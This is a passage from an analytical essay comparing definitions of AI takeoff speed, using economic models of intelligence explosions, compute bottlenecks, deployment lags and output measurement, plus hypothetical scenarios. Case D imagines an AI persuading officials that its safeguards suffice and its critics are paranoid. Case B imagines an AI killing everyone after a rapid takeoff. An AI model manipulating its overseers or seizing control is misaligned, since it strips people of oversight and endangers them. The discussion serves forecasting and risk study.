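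Lifland still expected a fairly short takeoff, partly because compute would keep growing. The model gave him a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he put the median at two years and the 80th percentile at about ten.

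Lifland also warned against estimating takeoff length by subtracting one median forecast date from another. His median date was about 2032 for the automated coder and about 2035 for top-expert-dominating AI, but his median time between them was only about 1.25 years. For example, suppose three futures are equally likely, with the automated coder arriving in 2028, 2032 or 2034 and the later milestone in 2029, 2040 or 2035 respectively. The median dates, 2032 and 2035, are three years apart, but the gaps are one, eight and one years, so the median gap is one year.

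In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project began simulating the time needed to train a new model before researchers can benefit from a software improvement. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. A forthcoming evaluation of research taste had the opposite effect, leading Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly AI acquires that skill. The group also clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

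Brendan, a forecaster who joined the update, worried that AI research involves more sequential steps than the model includes. In a quarter of his simulations, he therefore set a six-month minimum on the time from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI.

Many of the model's inputs are educated guesses. To estimate how fast research taste improves, the group originally looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, trusted the model's takeoff forecasts less than its timeline forecasts, and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than those about input values. He was also unsure about the model's link between early AGI and a short takeoff, because if AGI comes late, so much compute will have accumulated that takeoff could be extremely fast.

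METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model's complexity. METR used 8 parameters instead of 33, and noted that changing whether the length of tasks AI can handle grows faster than exponentially, a single setting in the larger model, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That setting mainly affects when takeoff starts, so the criticism applies more to the group's timelines than to its estimate of how long takeoff lasts.

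"Takeoff" can also mean the starting event. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median estimate for AI takeoff is the end of 2028, and by "takeoff" they mean the full automation of AI research.

### A software-driven intelligence explosion

Forethought, the research organization where Davidson now works, has concentrated on what happens after AI research is fully automated, especially a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves the algorithms, data and code used to build AI while the stock of chips stays fixed. Software matters most in the short term because a company can use a better AI for research almost immediately, whereas better chips may require years of manufacturing and construction.

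According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and his colleague Houlden based their estimate of such an explosion mainly on how much less compute AI has needed over time to reach the same performance. They converted these efficiency gains into a number of additional AI workers running in parallel. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural measure, since a thousand more researchers of the same quality may be worth less than a few better ones.

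Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, make the current case for an explosion. They assume AI that matches experts at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that a single leading developer's compute could then support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading developers now employ. Each software improvement would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would then find the next improvement.

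The main parameter is r, the returns to research effort. It measures whether this growing workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1.

To see why, suppose twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Each doubling of software efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but the AI workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before. This factor is about 0.89 if r is 1.2, 0.72 if r is 1.9, and 1.19 if r is 0.8.

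Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times faster than today's pace within about 1.5 years of full automation. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is large.

This result describes only the pace of progress. To estimate when superintelligence will arrive, a forecaster would also need to know how much progress separates it from expert-level AI. If that gap is ten years of progress at today's pace, the last part of it could pass in months, but if it is several centuries, even a tenfold acceleration would leave decades. Having more AI researchers also does not guarantee having smarter ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence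 Explosion?*, note that explosive growth in algorithms would produce explosive growth in intelligence only if intelligence keeps rising without limit as effective training compute grows.

### Whether computing power limits AI research

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a software explosion by definition adds no chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites two works for the argument that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold progress back. One is by Whitfill and Wu, and the other by Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Ho and Whitfill's high values of r don't contradict this argument, because r concerns diminishing returns, and a lack of compute could stop an explosion even if r is above 1.

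Whitfill and Wu's model makes this precise. The quality of an AI company's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

K is compute for experiments, L is research labor, and F combines them into research effort. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at once. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last.

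Once AI can do all the research, L grows along with A. How much this raises research effort depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labor can replace compute. Suppose labor and compute count equally, both start at 1, and labor grows to 100 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, it does not quite double, and no amount of additional labor could more than double it.

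When σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, or equivalently r > 1. Whitfill and Wu cite work by Ege Erdil and colleagues that found this possible, though the evidence was imperfect and mixed. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu think that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew. This suggests that compute can readily replace labor, and gives a σ of 2.58.

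But the companies' largest models were growing too, so testing an idea at close to full scale took more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. This version of the model therefore nearly rules out an explosion, while the version based on raw compute leaves one possible.

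Neither estimate is strong. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

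How much limited compute slows AI research depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict what will work at full scale. If researchers can learn the same thing from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind does not affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. But if AI keeps getting better at learning from small experiments, the effect is similar to adding more compute. This ability is close to what the AI Futures Project means by research taste. Its model treats compute as a bottleneck and estimates how far better judgment can relieve it.

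Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments and might get better at it, but that small experiments may reveal little about much larger systems.

Tasks that AI can't do could also hold research back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI, efficiency (more research from the same compute) and capability (fewer research tasks that need people). Research tasks are complements in its model, so if only efficiency improved, the tasks that need people would increasingly limit the pace of research. For AI to keep speeding up research, the share of tasks that need people would have to keep shrinking.

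Training also takes time. A large run can last three months or more, which would limit how many generations of AI fit into a year even if each were much better than the last. Companies can partly get around this by improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

They think productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close. Better estimates of r would require data on how companies divide their research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Much of this data exists only inside the companies, and the figures they publish voluntarily are incomplete.

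## Why AI capability and measured output can move apart

AI could pass every milestone in the capability definition without an immediate change in measured world output. Before measured output rises, someone has to offer the AI at a price worth paying, companies have to reorganize around it, the work that AI can't do has to keep pace, and statisticians have to count the results. A problem at any of these steps can change when output accelerates, but it changes whether takeoff counts as fast or slow only if it affects some doublings more than others.

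### Deployment lag

Deployment lag is the delay between when a capability first exists and when it is used widely enough to change economic statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, give two main causes. Companies need time to acquire enough of a new technology for it to matter, and time to make the complementary investments, such as new skills, data and business processes, needed to use it well. Both took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers, which spread through most industries and led to further inventions.

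At least half of US factories still had no electricity in 1919, about thirty years after the shift to modern alternating current began. Early adopters mostly wanted cheaper power for their existing layouts. The larger gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory and run assembly lines. Computers took about as long to spread. They reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5%, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. In both eras, growth in US output per hour of work was slow for about 25 years and then sped up for a decade (1915 to 1924 and 1995 to 2004).

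Measured productivity can fall when companies first adopt AI. Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. The company assigns ten of them to prepare data and redesign its processes for AI, so output falls to $9 million and measured productivity falls by 10%. Those ten people have built something valuable, but national statistics usually don't count it as output. The next year all 100 return to their normal work, and the new processes raise output to $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22% that year, although it is only 10% above where it started.

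The same three economists developed this idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), named for the shape of the dip and recovery on a graph. They found that this kind of uncounted investment had substantially distorted productivity figures for software, and less so for computer hardware.

Some early losses are real, however. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, before the spread of chatbots. Productivity was initially about 1.3% lower for each standard deviation increase in a factory's AI use. A method meant to isolate cause and effect gave a loss of about 44%, but this applies only to factories on the margin of adopting AI, not to typical users. At older factories, about half the loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well before. The early adopters that survived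 went on to grow faster on average, especially the younger ones.

In 2021, only 22.8% of US factories used any AI, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Managers most often blamed the cost or said they had no use for it.

Regulation can extend the lag. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing housing or medicine, so very powerful AI tools could exist without making most people rich. Economic models often leave out such limits. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, includes bottlenecks between tasks, for example, but not laws that might stop companies from automating the work of lawyers or judges.

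Deployment lag delays the effect of new AI capabilities on measured output, but whether it changes a takeoff's classification depends on how the lag varies. If the lag is always five years, output follows the same path five years later, and a slow takeoff still counts as slow.

If companies adopt AI at different times, a sudden jump in capability raises output gradually. For example, an AI could appear overnight that would double world output once everyone used it. If adoption took ten years, the AI would add about 7 percentage points to yearly growth, which is too little for output to double in one year or even four.

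The lag can also shrink as AI improves, perhaps because better AI helps companies install it. If AI from 2030 takes eight years to affect output, and much better AI from 2035 takes only two or three, the effects of both appear in the statistics in 2037 or 2038. Output then doesn't build up gradually, so takeoff looks fast even if AI improved steadily. The dip in the company example can also make takeoff look faster, since it lowers output just before the rise.

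### Bottlenecks and weak links

Even after companies adopt AI widely, the work it can't do may hold output down. Suppose an economy needs two kinds of task, with productivity a in one and b in the other, and

output = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b).

Both start at 1, so output is also 1. If AI multiplies a by 10, output rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5) = 1.82. If AI multiplies a by 1,000, output rounds to 2.00. By Amdahl's law, applied here to a whole economy, even infinite productivity in the first kind of task could not raise output above 2, because the second kind would still need as much effort as before.

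If AI gets ten times better at the first kind of task every year, output grows by 82% in the first year, 9% in the second and 1% in the third. Someone who looked only at output would think AI progress had stopped. Now suppose a stays at 1,000 for a decade, and then robots raise b tenfold within a year, so output jumps from 2.00 to 19.8.

Under Christiano's criterion, this is a fast takeoff, because the earlier boom fell just short of doubling output. But if other technologies had added 3% a year to growth, the boom would have doubled output within four years, and the takeoff would count as slow. In either case, output would be almost the same whether AI was ten times or a thousand times as productive as people at half of all work.

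In the earlier example of complementarity, people and AI added to each other's output, but AI could eventually do without people. Here the effect is different because both kinds of task are essential. The economist Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links, and argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of them. He adds that weak links may also speed up the risks from AI, since a malicious person could do great harm by using AI to attack a single essential system, such as the financial system.

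Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and the formula applies when σ is below 1. In the two-task economy, s and σ are both 0.5, so the limit is 2.

| Elasticity, σ | Software tasks (2% of spending) | Half of all labor (33%) | Half of all tasks (50%) |
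|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007-fold | 1.14-fold | 1.26-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.02-fold | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.75 | 1.06-fold | 3.4-fold | 8-fold |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, at which infinite productivity in half of all labor would raise output by just under 20%. At σ = 0.75, the same change would more than triple output. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured for an economy with advanced AI.

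Their historical evidence supports the idea that removing weak links matters more than improving machines at tasks they already do. They estimated that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened. But they relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks companies had automated in each period. When they halved its estimated rate of automation, the minimum gap between the rates at which machines and workers improved fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

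Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in output per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In that scenario, growth is also almost the same for about 75 years whether AI eventually automates every task or leaves 3% of tasks to people forever, so output would be almost useless as an early sign of which will happen.

In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches almost 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti roughly approximate this explosion with one equation. In that equation, income nearly triples in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense.

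### What full automation changes

The case for explosive growth assumes that AI and robots can do every task, so human labor no longer limits output. In the two-task economy, raising both a and b tenfold raises output tenfold, however hard it is to substitute one task for the other.

Trammell (2026) explains in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* how growth could continue from there. Suppose robots can make everything, including more robots, and each could make A robots a year if it did nothing else. If society devotes a share s of their output to building new robots, the number of robots grows at a yearly rate of sA. For example, if each robot could build two others a year and half of all output goes into building more, the number doubles every year. This growth requires no further improvement in technology.

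In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) likewise conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth. They think automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it unless production is automated too. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model once the last weak link disappears, so the dispute is mainly about whether and how soon that link will disappear.

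In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the weak-link model underestimates AI. In the model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks, but companies have strong incentives to aim research at the tasks holding them back. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers, which could grow much faster than the human workforce, and it doesn't distinguish ideas that improve AI from other ideas. Coey acknowledges that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

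The last bottleneck might be people checking what AI has done. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, will prevent an explosion. That oversight may prevent infinite growth, but it doesn't rule out a very large increase. According to Jones and Tonetti's formula, leaving people with tasks worth 1% of spending would allow output to rise about sevenfold if σ is 0.3, or a hundredfold if σ is 0.5. If that happened quickly enough, it could include several one-year doublings.

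Forecasts based on these arguments differ widely. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) largely accepts Jones's reasoning. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner, so it predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

Permanent bottlenecks make a takeoff less likely under the output definition. Temporary ones make a fast takeoff more likely if they all disappear at about the same time, because output then quickly catches up with years of AI progress. If they disappear one by one, growth can build gradually, and takeoff may count as slow even if AI improved in a few sudden jumps.

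### Cheap goods and new goods

World output combines different goods, so its growth depends on how statisticians weight them. A fixed-weight index values goods at the prices of a single year. A chained index, now the standard method, keeps updating the weights. Its growth rate is the average of all goods' growth rates, weighted by each good's current share of spending.

The two methods may give similar results for ordinary changes, but they give very different results when something becomes nearly free. Suppose people spend $95 on personal care and $5 on computing. The amount and price of care stay the same, while each year the amount of computing grows tenfold and its price falls by 90%. After three years, people still spend $5 on computing but have a thousand times as much of it.

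| Prices used | Growth in output over three years |
|---|---|
| First-year prices | 51-fold |
| Continuously updated prices (chained index) | 1.41-fold |
| Last-year prices | 1.05-fold |

At first-year prices, computing is worth $5,000 by the end, far more than everything else. At final-year prices, the original computing is worth only half a cent, so its growth adds just $5. With computing at a constant weight of 5%, the chained index grows about 12% a year.

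Christiano does not specify an index, but the choice could decide the outcome. Output in this example more than quadruples in the second year at first-year prices, but it never doubles within a year in the chained index, however long the pattern continues. If people got all the computing they wanted and its share of spending fell to 0.5%, another tenfold increase in computing would add only about 1% to chained output.

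Real statistics also have gaps between observations. Over the first year of the example, output grows by 45% at the old prices and 5% at the new ones, and statisticians have to choose how to average the two. When prices change this fast, measured growth depends heavily on the averaging method.

Returning to fixed prices would not solve the problem. Trammell imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. At the old price of orange juice, measured output would be enormous, but people would only have gained more juice than they could drink.

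New goods cause a different problem, since they have no earlier price to compare with. If a medicine goes on sale for $100 and a patient would have paid $1,000, the statistics leave out the other $900 of benefit. They can leave out the benefit of free software completely. The GDP-B project tries to measure these missing benefits by asking people how much money they would want to give up such products.

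However, benefits that the statistics miss reduce measured growth only if they are growing faster than output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that statistics missed many benefits of earlier technologies too. They cite several studies that found measurement errors were not the main reason productivity growth slowed after 2004.

Trammell's main objection would remain even if statisticians valued every new good perfectly. In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and food production grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances eventually grows by 1% a year. When people spend half their money on each, measured growth is 3%. As people get enough food and spend a larger share of their money on music, measured growth falls towards 1%, even though everyone is better off and nobody has less food than they would have had without the music.

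The order of events also affects measured output. If the quartets later disappeared, people would have the same food they would have had anyway, but measured output would be lower than if the quartets had never existed. Chained output is guaranteed to avoid such results only if everyone has the same tastes and would divide their spending in the same way at any income. These conditions don't hold in practice, since a billionaire spends a much smaller share of income on food than a poor person does.

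AI could make this effect much stronger by inventing new goods. In another of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but by then people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Measured growth stays constant forever. He compares this to books. Anyone can read *The Canterbury Tales* online for free, so readers spend their money on new books.

Full automation could therefore lower measured growth, if spending shifts towards goods that robots are slow to produce more of, or raise it, if spending shifts towards goods whose production grows especially fast. Trammell still finds the case for explosive growth powerful. His central estimate is that, if robots can do everything, growth will peak at a million to ten million times today's rate, though he gives a one-in-four chance that it will peak at no more than ten times today's rate. He also gives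 a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land or a desire for human contact, will permanently hold growth below that level.

Together these figures give about even odds that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate, or roughly 30% a year, which is far too slow for a one-year doubling. Trammell counts only growth rates that last long enough to raise output tenfold, so a shorter burst could still double output in a year. But his estimates imply close to a 50% chance that Christiano's one-year doubling never happens, even with extremely capable AI.

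### AI that nobody sells or can afford

A company might keep its best AI for its own research because the AI is dangerous or because the company wants to stay ahead of competitors. Such a system has no market price, and national accounts generally value a company's in-house research by what it costs. If a company spends $1 billion on computing to run an AI that does research worth $30 billion, measured output includes about $1 billion at first. The rest appears only if the research leads to something the company sells, or lowers its costs.

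Under Christiano's definition, whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow could depend on how one values AI research, partly because ordinary accounting leaves out much of the build-up when AI works mainly on improving AI. If the company developing the AI then releases a far better system to everyone, measured output rises from a low starting point, which makes the takeoff more likely to count as fast. If the company never releases the system, AI could become superintelligent without a takeoff in measured output.

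AI can also be too expensive to affect output. In Jones and Tonetti's model, companies automate a task only when a machine does it at least as cheaply as a person. Suppose an analyst charges $100 for a report and an AI can write an equally good one for $1,000. The AI can do the work, but companies have no reason to use it. If the AI's cost falls tenfold each year, the two prices are equal after a year, and companies begin to switch.

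Switching from human to AI labor adds nothing to productivity at first, because the report still costs $100. The gain comes the following year, when the AI's cost falls to $10 and companies can spend the other $90 on something else. Output therefore lags behind capability by more than the time it takes AI to match human costs.

High costs delay the economic effects of AI, and the way those costs fall can make takeoff look faster or slower. If one advance in chips makes AI affordable for thousands of tasks at once, growth may jump. If AI becomes affordable for one task at a time, growth may build over many years, even though the AI could do all the tasks from the start.

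### Output growth without more capable AI

Output can also rise while AI capability stays the same, because companies may take years to put existing AI to use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrate this with American drivers. In 2016, about 3.5 million people drove for a living, out of 122 million private-sector workers. If self-driving vehicles let 1.5 million people do the same work, the economy could produce as much with 120 million workers, so productivity would rise by about 1.7%. Spread over ten years, that gain would add 0.17 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They estimated that automating 60% of call-center work would raise productivity by another 1% in total.

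A rise in productivity may therefore reflect AI from many years earlier. Fortune (2026) reported Brynjolfsson's view that the United States was starting to benefit from its earlier investment in AI. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Rock thought these gains probably came from machine learning developed in the 2010s, and that generative AI was still too new to show up.

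A boom in data center construction can raise output before anyone uses the AI. Data centers count as investment when companies build them, whether or not the computers prove useful. Suppose spending on them rises from 1% to 3% of world output in one year. If builders employ people and machines that would otherwise be idle, this can add as much as 2% to output that year. If they take workers from other projects, it adds less. Keeping spending at 3% of output the next year adds nothing more to growth, so a boom can keep raising the growth rate only by getting bigger relative to the economy.

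Wider use and construction both bring some growth forward, which biases the output definition towards a slow takeoff. But they are unlikely to produce a four-year doubling by themselves, since that would take growth of about 19% a year, nearly twice what the fastest-growing East Asian economies sustained while catching up with richer countries. A much lower threshold, such as world growth of 5% a year, would be easier to cross without any advance in AI.

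## Cases that the two definitions classify differently

Deployment lags, bottlenecks and high prices can keep world output from tracking AI capability. The examples in this section show when this makes the two definitions classify a takeoff differently. Their dates are invented, and their figures for world output are for the start of each year. Whether AI counts as human-level does not depend on its cost, and "superintelligence" has the weaker of its two senses.

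### Case A: gradual on both measures

AI reaches human level in 2040 and superintelligence in 2065. World output is 100 in 2050, 200 in 2058, 400 in 2062, 800 in 2064 and 1,600 in 2065.

Takeoff lasts 25 years by Bostrom's measure, so it is slow. It is also slow by Christiano's criterion, because the four-year GDP doubling ends in 2062, before the first one-year doubling begins in 2064. His companion condition also holds, because an eight-year doubling ends before the two-year doubling begins.

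The two definitions agree here partly by coincidence. If AI had reached superintelligence in 2041 and governments had allowed people to use it only gradually, output could have followed the same path, but the takeoff would have been moderate rather than slow under Bostrom's definition.

### Case B: output on trend until a sudden end

In a hypothetical case, world output is 100 in 2030 and grows by 5% a year, reaching 134 in 2036. In March 2036, an AI goes from human level to superintelligence in two days, and it kills everyone the next day. This is a fast takeoff under Bostrom's definition, which measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence.

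The example follows Yudkowsky's forecast in his 2021 debate with Christiano. He argued that many forces keep world output on its trend, but that an AI building its own nanotechnology could avoid these constraints. He thought the company that ended the world might also have the technology for true self-driving cars, with regulatory approval still a few years away.

Christiano's criterion doesn't classify takeoff as fast or slow if output stops once there are no people. If the AI's own production counts as output, takeoff is fast if that production doubles within a year, but could even be slow if it grows more slowly at first.

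*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an economy after an AI takeover, in which software replaces human cognitive work and growth comes from accumulating computing power. It suggests growth of about 20% to 30% a year, at which output doubles in roughly 2.6 to 3.8 years. If growth later rose to 100% a year, the earlier doubling would satisfy Christiano's criterion even though it happened after the takeover. With no people left to buy anything, it is also unclear what prices to use when adding up the AI's products.

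A sudden end can also follow faster than ordinary growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) plots a version of Yudkowsky's forecast in which output follows a baseline scenario for AGI until 2030, instead of growing at a constant 5%. If weaker AI had doubled output between 2032 and 2036, the same three days in March could have ended a slow takeoff.

### Cases C and D: Kokotajlo's two scenarios

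Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* describes one future in which takeoff is slow but output accelerates suddenly, and another in which takeoff is fast but output accelerates gradually. Bostrom measures takeoff speed by elapsed time, but Kokotajlo looks at conditions before the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. In his sense, takeoff is slower if the period before that point includes smaller failures to learn from, varied AI systems, widespread alarm, many competing projects and a world already changing in strange ways.

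In the first scenario, case C, companies take years to put new technology to use:

| Start of year | AI | World output |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Developers demonstrate robots that could transform the economy | 100 |
| 2031 | AI is very profitable, and several accidents have alarmed the public | 109 |
| 2032 | AI reaches human level | 113 |
| 2033 | AI has been superintelligent for three months, and the robots from 2028 are only now coming into wide use | 116 |
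| 2034 | Superintelligent AI has transformed production | 464 |

In one case, annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% with no period of 30% growth in between. Output rises only 13% in the four years before 2033, far short of doubling, so takeoff is fast by Christiano's criterion. It is slow in Kokotajlo's sense because people have years of warning. Bostrom's definition classifies it as moderate because it takes nine months.

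In this scenario, AI could be very profitable without visibly changing world output, since sales of $1 trillion a year would be only 1% of a $100 trillion economy. But the scenario depends on a long lag. If the robots had begun to spread in 2030 and raised growth to 25% a year, output would have doubled by 2033 and takeoff would have been slow. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because he thought companies could develop AI products much faster than earlier products and deploy them before far better ones existed.

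In case D, a government joins with a leading technology company and takes over the country's major computing centers. Together they build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is better than people at science and at predicting human behavior, but worse at recognizing and handling objects. At $20 million for a working year of 2,000 hours, it is too expensive for most jobs, but a government could afford it as an adviser. Within weeks, it persuades officials that its safeguards are sufficient and that its critics are paranoid. By then the point of no return has passed, though the economy has barely changed.

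If the cost then falls tenfold each year, output might develop as follows:

| Start of year | Cost per hour of thought | World output |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $10,000 | 100 |
| 2031 | $1,000 | 106 |
| 2032 | $100 | 120 |
| 2033 | $10 | 160 |
| 2034 | $1 | 240 |
| 2035 | $0.10 | 500 |

Output more than doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's criterion. It is fast in Kokotajlo's sense because one project dominates and people have little warning. If limited computing power and the remaining restrictions delay superintelligence until 2034, the interval Bostrom measures lasts four years and takeoff is again moderate.

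Kokotajlo's scenarios therefore separate output from the things he cares about, but Christiano's and Bostrom's definitions don't give opposite results for them. They do if case D is changed so that the AI becomes superintelligent three days after reaching human level, while high costs, legal restrictions and the time needed to build factories keep output on the same path. Takeoff is then fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's.

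This version requires a superintelligence that, for four years, either can't remove those obstacles or doesn't want to. That is easier to imagine if people control the AI and ration its use than if it has already defeated its opponents and wants to expand.

### Case E: Hanson's rapid growth without a leader

Hanson expects output to grow explosively without any one project taking over. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in 2008, he estimated that the farming and industrial revolutions had made growth about 250 and 60 times as fast as before. He put the present doubling time at 15 years, so another change of that size would reduce it to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson himself wrote "a week to a month", which doesn't quite match his figures.)

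Hanson thought that if this transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would begin doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. That is close to Christiano's boundary between slow and fast takeoff. For takeoff to be slow, output would have to grow by another 91% over the three years, or about 24% a year, because the last normal year would add only about 5%. Hanson added that a transition like the agricultural revolution would be even more sudden.

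*AI Risk Again* (2023) describes a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which output might double every few months. For example, output might be 100 in 2041, 150 in 2045, 350 in 2049 and 700 in 2050, and then double every three months. This is a slow takeoff under Christiano's criterion, because output more than doubles between 2045 and 2049.

The start of takeoff is harder to identify under Bostrom's definition. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be brain emulations, which are computer models of particular people's brains. They would start out as capable as those people, but not necessarily smarter. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he estimated that after emulations arrived, ordinary AI might still need ten doublings of the economy to reach human level.

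Suppose emulations arrive in 2049 and the ten doublings begin in 2050. Ordinary AI then reaches human level in mid-2052. If superintelligence takes ten more doublings, it arrives at the start of 2055. Takeoff lasts six years measured from emulations, or two and a half years measured from ordinary AI. Both are moderate, but with the later starting point, the classification under Christiano's definition is settled three years before the period Bostrom measures begins.

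Neither definition measures whether one project is far ahead. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's reasons for thinking such a lead unlikely. A small team would have to discover an extremely powerful set of innovations in AI design and keep them secret while it outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson argued that system design had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. If he were wrong and one company owned every emulation, output and capability could still grow on the same schedule as they would with many owners.

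AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so Hanson's order of events now looks unlikely. But his argument about growth doesn't depend on that order, since any machine that could replace most workers might have the same effect.

### Cases F and G: superintelligence without explosive growth, and the reverse

In case F, AI reaches human level in June 2035 and becomes superintelligent four days later. World economic growth rises from 3% to 5% a year by 2040 and stays there. Takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition, but Christiano's criterion does not apply because output never doubles in a year.

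This could happen if work that AI can't do continues to limit production. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical tasks of this kind. If computing power is limited, people may keep doing some work because automating it would take too much of that power. If computing power grows without limit, people keep working in the model only if at least one essential physical task would take infinite computing power to automate.

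The second condition is hard to meet. Case F is more plausible for a decade or two than forever, because a superintelligence might design robots that could do the remaining work. The case could last longer if laws or people's preferences reserved some essential work for humans.

Many economists expect something similar but milder. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. On average, they gave this scenario a 14% chance of being the closest match to the world in 2030. Even assuming that it was, the median economist forecast US growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050, a rate at which an economy doubles in about 20 years. The US economy would then be 25% larger in 2050 than in their ordinary forecast.

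The scenario falls short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and the forecast is for one country. Still, the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how capable AI would become. Two people can therefore agree about how AI capabilities will develop during takeoff and still give opposite forecasts for economic output.

Case G is the reverse, explosive growth without superintelligence. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson describes a mechanism much like Trammell's robots that build robots. Factories can already double the stock of machines in weeks or months, so he thinks output could double every month or so if factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he said his growth forecast didn't depend on how fast machine intelligence increased.

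Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2040, when world output is 100. Companies spend four years developing robots and building factories to make them, and output reaches 135 in 2044. The robots then build more factories, and output reaches 300 in 2045. AI research stalls, however, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2070. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition but slow by Bostrom's.

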